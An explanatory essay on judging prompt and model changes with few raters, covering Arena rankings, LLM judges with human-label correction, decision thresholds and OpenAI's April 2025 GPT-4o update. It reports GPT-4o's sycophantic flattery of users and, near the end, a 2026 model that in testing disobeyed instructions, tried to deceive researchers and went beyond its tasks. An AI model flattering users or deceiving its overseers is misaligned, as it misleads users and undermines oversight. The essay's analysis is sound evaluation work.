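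Removing the most damaging votes, removing random votes and collecting new votes are different tests, and only collecting new votes corresponds to sampling error. A ranking that depends on two votes is usually a near tie, which a confidence interval would also show. With enough data, though, even a well-established difference can depend on a small share of the votes. If B beat A by 502,000 votes to 498,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but removing about 0.4% of the votes, all of them for B, could reverse the result.

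Rankings based on game results instead of amateur votes can be this sensitive too. In a dataset of 109,892 professional basketball games, removing 17 was enough to change the top team. The ranking from human ratings on MT-Bench, the fixed set of questions mentioned earlier, was much less sensitive, and changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert raters and carefully written questions may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that MT-Bench compared only six models, so the top two could have been further apart.

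People can also manipulate votes deliberately, and Arena tries to limit the damage by removing votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal.

### Reading a placement

Suppose the developer is choosing a model to run prompts A and B on, and sees that one candidate ranks 24th on Arena. The rank alone means little. Arena also publishes a *rank spread*, which runs from the best to the worst position that the models' confidence intervals allow. In one recent version of the text leaderboard, the model in 24th place had 3,995 votes, a score of 1,485 plus or minus 10, and a rank spread from 9th to 50th. The model in 21st place had almost the same score but 132,181 votes, and its rank spread was from 13th to 31st.

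Rank spreads are a cautious test when a developer is comparing only two models. On the same leaderboard, the first model scored 1,526 ± 10 and the third 1,511 ± 6. Their rank spreads overlap, so Arena treats them as tied. But the uncertainty in the difference between their scores is about √(10² + 6²), or 12 points, so chance alone would not usually produce a 15-point lead. The extra caution is sensible when someone is picking the leader out of hundreds of models.

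A new model's ranking needs particular care when it has few votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had equal numbers of comparisons, and that a newer model could otherwise appear stronger than it was. Arena reweights the votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. A new model's confidence interval will still be wide, though, because reweighting doesn't add votes.

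The developer should next look at the category closest to what their users do. A general score may depend heavily on poems and puzzles that never come up in a tool for accountants. Narrower categories have fewer votes, though, so their scores are less precise. Arena's top model in one category had a score of 1,564 from only 605 votes, with an interval of 25 points either way. If the intervals in the right category are too wide to separate two candidates, the overall leaderboard can help only if the developer has reason to think the two would compare similarly in that category and overall.

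Arena normally adjusts its text scores for style. It estimates how much voters reward features such as length and formatting, then how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer whose system prompt will set the length and format. The unadjusted ranking is closer to what visitors chose, so it suits a developer who plans to keep the model's usual style.

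Neither version fully separates style from substance. An answer may be longer because it contains a necessary step, and Caoui's results suggest that people want different styles for different tasks. Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. In August 2025, it stopped adjusting the search leaderboard for style by default while it studied the difference.

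Finally, the developer has to consider whether Arena's voters and their questions resemble the target population. They probably match reasonably well for a general chatbot aimed at people who already like AI. The match is likely to be worse for a product that serves older people, works in one specialized field or depends on long relationships with its users. In those cases, a 20-point lead is too small to rely on, because a modest difference in taste could reverse a 53% preference.

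The leaderboard is therefore most useful for drawing up a shortlist. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 29 points, so Arena's voters should prefer Carbon's answers about 54% of the time, but Carbon cost about five times as much for a typical task. A small developer could reasonably try the cheaper model first and show both models' answers to a random sample of their own users. The leaderboard can't help choose between prompts A and B, because nobody on Arena has voted on them.

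## Getting more information from the same few raters

The developer still needs a few people's time to choose between prompts A and B, but setting up the comparison carefully makes each of their judgments more informative with almost no extra effort.

### Setting up the comparison

Raters shouldn't know which answer came from the new prompt. The developer, and volunteers who want the project to succeed, may favor the new version. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of how websites try to get AI search tools to cite them, gives the same advice for AI judges. Regular users may still recognize the old prompt's style. The developer can check by asking each volunteer at the end to guess which answers were new. If nearly everyone guesses correctly, some votes may reflect a wish to help the project.

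The order of the answers should be random, because some people favor whichever answer they see first. If a quarter of raters always chose the answer on the left and the rest were evenly split, B would get 62.5% of the votes by always appearing on the left. Putting B on the left exactly half the time removes this advantage, but the votes of raters who always choose the left still carry no information about which answer is better. If 65% of the other raters preferred B, its expected share would be only about 61%.

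Each rater should see both prompts' answers to the same question. Besides the gain from pairing, this keeps differences in raters' strictness out of the comparison, because someone who scores everything low can still say which of two answers is better. In Sadab and Sakhawat's emoji ratings, differences between raters accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, and differences in sentence difficulty for only 7.3%.

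Asking "Which answer is better?" makes raters weigh accuracy, length and tone together. Two volunteers who agree that answer B is more accurate but too long can still vote differently. Separate questions about accuracy and length would show the developer what to keep and what to fix. Some qualities are much easier to judge consistently than others. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites research on empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement. The developer should still choose one question in advance to decide the result, because each extra question gives an answer another chance to win by luck.

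Finally, raters should write down a reason for each vote before they talk to each other. The reasons help the developer separate faults from matters of taste, and can suggest a simpler fix. If six of the nine people who preferred B mention its clearer layout, a small edit to A might achieve the same thing.

### Curated or real questions

The questions should normally be a random sample of what users ask. A developer with few votes may want to choose questions that make the difference between variants easier to see. Lee recommends such curated questions for comparing variants on a small budget, and open-ended ones for predicting how a model will do in real use. Lee also warns that margins from a curated set may not carry over to real use.

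For example, suppose the developer wrote B to improve step-by-step instructions, which 20% of users' questions require. On those questions 80% of people prefer B, and on the rest they are evenly split. Across real use, B would get 56% of votes (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), and detecting that preference with 90% power would take about 731 votes. A test using only questions that require instructions would take about 29.

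But those 29 votes don't measure preferences on the other 80% of questions. If only 40% of people prefer B on those, its overall share is 48%, and relying on the curated test would mean choosing the prompt that most users like less.

The developer could test both kinds of question and weight the results by how common each kind is, but in this example that would take only about 6% fewer votes than a simple random sample. Curated questions therefore need fewer votes almost entirely because they test only whether the rewrite did what the developer wrote it to do, which is easier to determine. This is worth checking first, since a rewrite that fails on the questions it should do best on isn't worth testing further, but a rewrite that passes still needs a test on real questions.

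### More people or more questions each

If another person cost no more time than another question, the developer should always add people. A new person brings new tastes as well as a new question. But finding and briefing someone takes time, so asking only one question each can be wasteful. If every question is different, the most efficient number per person is

√((time to recruit a person / time per question) × (1 − ICC)/ICC)

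If recruiting someone takes ten minutes, each question takes two minutes, and the ICC (the similarity between one person's votes) is 0.2, this gives √(5 × 4), or between four and five questions per person. In two hours, the developer could ask ten people one question each and get ten independent votes. Asking six people five questions each would give the equivalent of about 17 independent votes, and asking four people ten each would give about 14.

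Adding raters is especially useful where tastes differ. Pandita and colleagues looked for the best balance between raters and items on a fixed budget. On DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, the best number of raters per conversation by one measure was 40 when the analysis ignored each rater's habits and 100 when it included them. For the toxicity ratings described earlier, the number rose from 9 to 20. Adding questions is more useful when people mostly agree about each answer but the winner changes from one question to the next, as it might for prompts that write code.

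To invite a random sample of users instead of making an open call, the developer can randomly shuffle a list of accounts active in the past month and invite people from the top in batches of about 20. The invitation should describe a short task, offer everyone the same small reward and leave out any mention of a new version. Before inviting the next batch, the developer should send two reminders to anyone who hasn't replied, because moving quickly down the list would favor the people who respond fastest.

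### Correcting an LLM judge with a few human labels

An LLM judge can compare answers to hundreds of questions in minutes, but its preferences may differ from people's. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, introduced with colleagues in 2023, uses a small number of human judgments, or labels, to correct the judge. With 80 questions from users, it might go like this:

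1. The judge compares both prompts' answers to all 80 questions and picks B for 56 of them, or 70%.
2. The developer chooses 25 of the 80 at random, and people compare those answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They pick B for 14, or 56%.
3. On the same 25 questions, the judge picked B for 18, or 72%. It therefore overstated B's share by 16 percentage points.
4. Subtracting 16 points from the judge's 70% gives a corrected estimate of 54%.

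The developer can also get 54% by starting from the people's 56%. The judge chose B on 72% of the 25 questions and 70% of the full 80, so the 25 were slightly more favorable to B, and the developer subtracts two points. In practice, programs multiply this adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the judge predicts people's choices. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased with any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone.

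The gain depends on *r*, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With *n* human labels among *N* items, the labels are worth

*n* / (1 − *r*²(1 − *n*/*N*))

With 80 items and an *r*² of 0.4, 25 labels are worth 25/0.725, or about 34 labels. Having the judge score more items would help a little, but even an unlimited number would only raise this to about 42.

Arawjo considers a judge worth using if *r*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The table applies the formula to the correlations Arawjo found between AI judges and people on real data.

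| What people judged | Correlation with AI judges | *r*² | What 25 labels among 80 items are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store reviews | 0.82 | 0.67 | 46 |
| Privacy, averaged over at least 50 people per item | 0.73 | 0.53 | 39 |
| Chatbot answers on Arena | 0.24 | 0.06 | 26 |
| Translations | 0.22 | 0.05 | 26 |

The judges added the equivalent of one label on Arena votes, which are the closest match to a comparison of two prompts. Many of these judges were small models, so a stronger one might do better. But no judge can fully predict a single person's vote when people disagree, which may be why the correlation was much higher for privacy ratings averaged over dozens of people.

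### High agreement doesn't prevent false alarms

Many researchers check that an LLM judge agrees with people on a small sample, then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. Arawjo's simulations show that this is unsafe even when agreement is excellent. For ratings from 1 to 5, false alarms (tests that find a difference that doesn't exist) were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect", and fell to the normal rate only above 0.99. With pass/fail grades, better agreement reduced false alarms, but about 37% of tests still produced one at an agreement of 0.81.

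This happens because agreement and bias are largely separate. A judge might match people closely but give every answer from B an extra 0.1 points. Agreement would remain high, since 0.1 is tiny compared with the difference between a good answer and a bad one. But over hundreds of questions, a test would easily detect B's undeserved advantage. A noisier judge with the same bias would agree less with people, and its noise would make the bias harder to detect.

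Arawjo gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score from six AI judges had an agreement of 0.66 with human raters, and a test on the AI scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). After a correction based on 30 human labels per topic, the AI scores no longer showed a significant difference either (p = 0.31).

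A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In another invented example, a developer adds style rules to a system prompt to make its answers plainer and shorter. The judge favors long answers and rates the two versions equally. Correcting its scores with human scores for 15 items per version puts the new prompt ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true advantage of 1.5. The judge's agreement with the human scores was 0.83 before the correction, so an agreement check would not have revealed the problem.

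The 15-item minimum in evalstats also applies to the human labels used for the correction, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. With very few labels, the program can't reliably estimate how much weight to give the judge's scores, and the result can be worse than using the human labels alone. The package's main function also requires at least 50 items scored by the judge. The correction needs labels that weren't used to improve the judge's instructions, because otherwise the judge would seem more accurate on those items than on the rest.

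### How many human reviews are needed

Kim derives the same formula from research on missing data and uses it to plan a study. If a test would need *n** human reviews without a judge, it needs at least *n**(1 − *r*²) with one, however many items the judge scores. If *n** is 200 and *r*² is 0.7, the minimum is 60. In that case, 65 human reviews are enough with 2,000 judge scores, and 100 are enough with 400.

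Detecting a 60% preference takes 263 votes. A judge with an *r*² of 0.4 could at best reduce that to 158, or to 248 with the *r*² of 0.06 from Arena votes.

Kim also recommends collecting more human reviews where the judge predicts people poorly. With 500 items on which *r*² is 0.8 and 500 on which it is 0.3, the best split needs 94 reviews and an even split needs about 101. The saving is small, and the developer has to know in advance where the judge is weak. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, report results from using the judge's own confidence to guide the split. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In one bad case, the judge was almost certain that a group of answers was right, so the group got five labels instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of those answers.

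Liu and colleagues recommend a simpler method. The developer sorts the items by the judge's score, divides them into groups, has raters label the same share of each group, chosen at random, and averages their labels. For 80 questions, this could mean five groups of 16, with five questions labeled in each. The judge's scores are used only to spread the labels evenly and aren't included in the average. When the researchers used ten groups and labeled a quarter of the items, adding even the best possible linear correction reduced the remaining squared error by only 1% to 5%.

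On Arena votes, grouping reduced the squared error by about 7% with one judge and 14% with another. These judges differed from Arawjo's, so the two studies together are fairly good evidence that an LLM judge saves few human votes when people compare chatbot answers.

### Why volunteers' ratings break the correction

PPI assumes that the labeled items are a random sample. Selection chances can differ between items if the developer sets them, because the analysis can then weight each label correctly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to rankings in which earlier votes affect which models people compare next. But nobody sets the chance that an annoyed user clicks thumbs down. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out that when the chance of having a label depends on the label's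 value, every method gives biased results, including an analysis of the human labels alone.

Suppose 80% of a product's users are satisfied, but dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave a rating. Only 44% of the ratings will be positive. An LLM judge reads all the conversations and correctly estimates 80% satisfaction, and the developer checks the judge against the ratings. If the judge can recognize every unhappy user, it will also give 44% for the rated conversations, so the developer will find no error and leave the estimate at 80%. If it can't tell happy users from unhappy ones at all, it will give 80% for the rated conversations too. The developer will then conclude that the judge overestimates satisfaction by 36 points and lower the correct estimate from 80% to 44%. A real judge would fall somewhere in between.

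Arawjo simulated a milder problem, in which people choose suspicious or borderline items to label. Corrected tests still gave false alarms 5% to 6% of the time on average, but in the worst cases the rate reached 18% to 59%, depending on the test.

The 12 raters volunteered, so their preferences may differ from those of other users. Even if the developer assigns them questions at random, the corrected result would estimate only what these volunteers would prefer across all 80 questions.

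### A one-day test

If the developer could run the 12-volunteer test again from the beginning, one working day would be enough for this plan:

1. Early in the morning, stop editing both prompts. Write down the smallest preference that would justify switching, the main question for raters ("Which answer would you rather have received?"), and how to count ties.
2. Draw 36 questions at random from the past month's use and remove private details. Without logs, ask each volunteer for the last three questions they asked an AI assistant, before telling them about the test.
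3. Generate one answer to each question with each prompt, using the same model and settings. Keep the bad ones. Randomly choose 18 questions for which B's answer goes on the left, and store the key where neither the raters nor the developer will see it.
4. Invite 20 users chosen at random from the account list. Show them both prompts' answers to their own latest question, in random order, and send reminders at midday and in the afternoon.
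5. Give each volunteer three of the 36 questions, with no question going to two people. For each one, they choose left, right or no difference, and write a sentence explaining why.
6. Before opening the key, try to reproduce every fault that anyone reported, on both prompts. A serious fault in B means fixing it and testing again, whatever the votes say.
7. Open the key and count one verdict per volunteer, for the prompt that person chose more often. Apply the sign test to the verdicts, and report the randomly chosen users separately, along with how many of the 20 replied.

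The plan leaves out the LLM judge, which would probably add little. A developer can run one on the same 36 questions afterwards and calculate *r*² to see whether it would be useful next time.

If 65% of votes would favor B and the ICC is 0.2, asking each volunteer three questions instead of one raises B's chance of a significant win from 15% to about 22%. The test will still usually be inconclusive about a preference of that size. By the evening, the developer should still have a list of reproducible faults, 36 written reasons and a first set of votes from people who didn't volunteer.

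## Deciding whether the evidence is strong enough to act on

The one-day test will probably end without a significant result, and the developer will still have to run one of the two prompts the next morning. Keeping prompt A is also a decision, and it means worse results if B is better.

### Waiting for proof or taking the leader

The cautious policy is to keep A until B passes a test, such as winning 10 of 12 votes. This makes sense if A already works well and a wrong switch would do far more damage than a missed improvement. It also makes sense if the person proposing the change profits from it.

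*An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows how a regulator can set the threshold for drug approval based on companies' profit motive. A drug company knows more about its drug than the regulator does, and it profits from approval even if the drug is useless. Running a trial of a useless drug pays only if the chance of passing, multiplied by the profit from approval, exceeds the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore deter such trials by setting the test's false-alarm rate at the trial's cost divided by that profit. For an average late-stage drug trial, this gives about 15%, three times the usual 5%.

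Prompts are much cheaper to test, so the same reasoning can lead to a stricter rate. If a contractor earns $1,000 when a prompt ships and each test costs $20, the rate should be 2%. The argument doesn't apply to developers who test prompts for their own products and bear the consequences of a bad choice, though they may still be too fond of the new wording.

*Statistical decision theory*, which Abraham Wald developed, judges a decision rule by how well things turn out on average when people follow it. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) argues that doctors should use it to choose treatments. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives three objections to choosing by significance test. The usual error rates are conventions, and nobody has shown why a patient should accept a 5% risk of a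 false positive and a 10% to 20% risk of a false negative. The tests also don't account for how much harm each error does, and they don't extend easily to more than two options.

Manski and Tetenov (2020), in *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs*, recommend choosing the treatment with the better average result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. In one of their examples, 19.2% of 99 patients given two antiviral drugs died, compared with 25% of 100 patients on standard care alone. The difference wasn't significant, and the trial's investigators concluded that they had observed no benefit.

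Suppose the drugs really did lower mortality from 25% to 20%. After a trial of this size, doctors who waited for a statistically significant result would wrongly stay with standard care 86.8% of the time, compared with 21.2% for doctors who chose whichever treatment did better in the trial. If the drugs instead raised mortality to 30%, the first group would hardly ever adopt them, while the second would adopt them about a fifth of the time.

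To compare the policies, Manski and Tetenov multiply the chance of a wrong choice by the extra deaths it would cause, then find the mortality rates at which the product is largest. With 100 patients per group, this worst case is 7.1 extra deaths per 100 patients for the significance test and 1.2 for choosing whichever treatment had fewer deaths in the trial. The significance test would need 4,000 patients per group to do as well.

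The much larger Recovery trial later found that this pair of drugs didn't reduce deaths. Choosing the leading treatment would therefore have been a mistake, but apart from side effects it would have done fairly little harm, because the two treatments were about equally good. Manski and Tetenov favor treating the options equally only when doctors haven't had time to perfect standard care, nobody running the trial has a financial conflict of interest, and the trial reports every outcome that matters to patients.

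*Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) applies similar reasoning to marketing, where a company might try two email subject lines on part of a mailing list and send the better one to everyone else. If both work equally well, mistakenly declaring one better does no harm as long as switching is free. But a larger test exposes more people to the worse version and leaves fewer to benefit from the result. Feit and Berman derive the test size that gives the best overall outcome.

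Suppose a small product expects 10,000 conversations before its next rewrite, about 70% of users are satisfied, and two prompts typically differ by about two percentage points. A test with 80% power to detect that difference would need about 8,200 conversations per prompt, or 16,400 in total, which is more than the product will have. Under Feit and Berman's formula, the developer tests each prompt on about 820 conversations, then uses the one that scored higher for the rest. This method picks the worse prompt about one time in five, mostly when the two are nearly equal.

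The formula assumes that the test users are a random sample, that the score captures everything the developer cares about, and that there was no reason before the test to expect either version to be better. A team that has refined a prompt for a year probably does have reason to expect it to be better than a new one.

Decision theory can justify the cautious policy too. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, explain that the two policies follow from different views of how bad each kind of error is. Taking the leader is equivalent to a test with a 50% false-alarm rate, and it protects best against the worst case if harms and missed gains of the same size matter equally. By the same standard, a one-sided 5% test is best only for someone who considers a harm about 102 times as bad as a missed gain of the same size, a ratio few developers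 would give if asked.

### How sure the developer has to be

Let *p* be the probability that B is better, *G* the gain from switching if it is, and *L* the loss if it isn't. On average, switching gains *pG* and loses (1 − *p*)*L*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*)

If *L* and *G* are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the developer should choose whichever version is ahead. If a wrong switch would lose five times as much as a right one would gain, perhaps because customers who get bad answers cancel, the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83.

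With the flat prior from "Reading a small count of preferences", nine votes out of 12 give a 0.95 probability that most people prefer B, so the developer should ship it. The skeptical prior gives 0.80, so the developer should hold it back. If a reasonable change of prior reverses the decision, there are too few votes to decide. With 90 votes out of 120, the developer should ship B under either prior.

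Colleagues with different priors can agree on a decision rule before they see the votes. Armstrong and colleagues describe a proposal by the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a group chooses the rule that makes the worst expected result for any member as mild as possible. Everyone has to commit in advance, because some members will want to back out once they know the result. A small team can do much the same by writing down *L*, *G* and the prior before opening the answer key.

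The threshold is sensitive to how the developer estimates *L* and *G*, which are averages over all the ways the switch could turn out. Under the skeptical prior, the average preference margin is about 8 percentage points if most people prefer B, but only about 4 if most prefer A, because nine votes for B make a strong preference for A unlikely. Suppose the harm grows with the margin, and each point in A's favor does five times as much harm as a point in B's favor does good. Then *L* is about 2.4 times *G*, the threshold falls to 0.70, and even the skeptical developer should ship. The threshold of 0.83 is right if *L* itself is five times *G*.

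Being able to undo the change also lowers *L*. Suppose a worse prompt does five times as much harm in a week as a better one does good. If the developer would spot and remove a bad prompt within two weeks but keep a good one for 26, *L* is 10, *G* is 26 and the threshold is 0.28, so trying B briefly could be worthwhile even if it were probably worse.

That calculation depends on the developer noticing the problem. If users rarely complain and the developer measures nothing else, a bad prompt could stay in place for all 26 weeks, and the threshold would be 0.83 again. Restoring the old prompt also can't undo some losses, such as a database that a user deleted on advice the model gave under the new prompt.

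### Why the probability can't allow for selection bias

The posterior probability of 0.95 is correct only if the volunteers are a random sample of the target population. If people who like B are 1.5 times as likely to volunteer as people who like A, most users prefer B only when more than 60% of potential volunteers do. With a flat prior on the volunteers' preferences, the probability that most users prefer B is then 0.83, just below the threshold. If people who like B are twice as likely to volunteer, it falls to 0.68.

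Self-selection creates what Manski calls an *identification problem*, which would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. The developer can put a prior on how much more likely B's supporters are to volunteer, but can't tell from the votes alone whether that prior is right.

The case for choosing the leading option has the same limit. Manski and Tetenov's calculations assume random assignment, and Feit and Berman's assume random samples. Both sets of calculations show that acting on a noisy result can be sensible, but they don't justify acting on a biased one.

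### Four signs that a result is too weak

Before relying on a result, the developer can check it for four weaknesses, each of which calls for a different response.

| Weakness | In the nine-to-three vote | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The interval includes both a worthwhile gain and a real harm | Nearly, at 0.47 to 0.91 | Collect more votes |
| Leaving out one rater reverses the result | No, B would still lead by eight to three | Ship reversibly |
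| A plausible difference in who responds could explain the result | Yes, if B's supporters were three times as likely to volunteer | Change the measure |
| New raters don't repeat the result | Unknown | Keep the old version |

The developer has to decide in advance what counts as a worthwhile gain and a real harm. If switching is worthwhile at 60% and harmful at 45%, the Wilson interval for nine votes out of 12 includes 60% but not 45%. The skeptical prior gives a range of about 42% to 69%, which includes both. More independent votes would narrow either range. If collecting them would be more trouble than a wrong choice, the developer should choose the version with more votes.

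One rater matters most when people judge many questions each. Suppose ten raters judge 12 questions each and B wins by 63 votes to 57, but one rater chose B all 12 times. Without that person, A leads by 57 to 51. A limited release can replace this one person's taste with the reactions of many users. The developer gives B to a randomly chosen tenth of users, sets a date for reviewing the results, and keeps A ready to restore. (This check concerns whole people. Removing the few most damaging votes, as in the Arena study described earlier, answers a different question.)

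If a difference in who responded could explain the result, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on who volunteers, such as answers from randomly chosen users or the rate at which all users have to rephrase their questions. For thumbs ratings in an A/B test, the developer can use the odds ratio to see how large a change in clicking habits would be needed to explain the result.

Failing to repeat the result counts against B only if the new test was large enough. Even if 65% of people preferred B, a new group of 12 would give it six votes or fewer about 21% of the time. If a large enough test shows no preference for B, the developer should keep A and not look for reasons why the new raters were unusual.

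Given the nine-to-three vote, if the prompt writes recipe suggestions, I would ship B in a way that is easy to undo. If it writes database commands, I would keep A while collecting feedback from randomly chosen users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case of a company acting on favorable feedback and regretting it. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

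*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes a related explanation by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A developer can guard against this by also asking people who didn't write the prompt to judge some of the answers.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many versions of the update, then chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from a version known as HH and were more likely to come back each day.

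The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off. One member said it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly off", but that hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI suggests.

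OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the company decided to launch because the users who tried the model had liked it. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

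Going back to an old version is safe only if that version doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI's previous version, known as GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the improvements in mathematics, science and coding that came with it.

### Why more users would not have helped

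HH would probably have passed all four checks. New users would have liked it too, and no single person's taste explained its success. The daily return rate also counted everyone in the test, whether or not they clicked a button. But the test measured whether users liked the model and came back, while OpenAI wanted to know whether it was good for them.

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to help evaluate it. Different people may have supplied the two sets of ratings, but both sets favored responses that people liked immediately. Testing with new people won't expose a fault if their ratings favor it too.

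OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, but only if the company measures satisfaction well. A daily return rate covers a longer period than a thumbs rating, yet HH still did well on it.

Average results can also hide serious harm to a few people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 10,000 users, that would be about seven people. If they used ChatGPT more than before, they would raise the engagement figures. In a monthlong study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a good reason not to treat more use as evidence of benefit, even though it doesn't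 prove that heavy use caused those outcomes.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days. But the cases show how large *L* can be for a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that a company can't estimate *L* from average preferences.

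### Weighing a tester's unease

Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. OpenAI also concluded that it should have paid more attention to the testers. Both judgments are reasonable, but they came after the testers had turned out to be right. As with Anthropic's postmortems, false alarms rarely become public.

Lambert says that models often feel odd and that the cause can be very hard to identify. Researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and OpenAI had many favorable measurements. Lambert also says the new GPT-4o may have been a better assistant for most conversations and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate.

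Testers' doubts about an update should count for less the more often they also raise doubts about good updates. Suppose a company is 95% confident that an update is good before its testers raise doubts, and that they raise doubts about roughly 60% of bad updates. If they also doubt 20% of good updates, the company's confidence should fall to 86%. If they doubt only 10% of good updates, it should fall to 76%. A company that requires 83% confidence to launch should therefore launch in the first case and hold back in the second. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to tell which case applies. A company could collect its own by recording every tester's doubts before each launch and how the launch turned out.

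Some tester will nearly always be uneasy about a launch, so letting one tester's doubts block it would stop many good changes. A short pause to investigate those doubts sacrifices much less. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so a two-day delay would lose about 3% of an update's useful life. If a bad launch does five times as much harm as a good one does good, pausing would be worthwhile even if only one in about 170 pauses prevented a bad launch.

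During those two days, the testers should look for examples. They could take 50 real conversations in which users describe a plan or an opinion, generate answers with the old and new models, and have people count unearned praise without knowing which model wrote which answer. The testers would then have a specific fault to report or a measured difference, rather than a vague feeling. If they find nothing, the company can release the update to a small share of users and keep counting. This wouldn't catch every problem, but it would have had a good chance of catching one as conspicuous as HH's flattery.

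### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, including its personality and reliability, as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates.

It also planned an early "alpha" phase that interested users could join. Because these users would be volunteers, the phase would be better for finding faults than for measuring what most users want.

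Commercial pressure still favored the old measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A year later, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report, described OpenAI as putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it should.

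In September 2026, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of what its own staff found, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would carry out without human help. But in internal testing, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

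The cancellation is good evidence that internal warnings can now stop a launch with large expected benefits. However, Astra's testers could point to specific, serious misbehavior, while HH's testers mostly felt that the model was too eager to please. It is still unclear what OpenAI would do with a warning like that when users love the new version.
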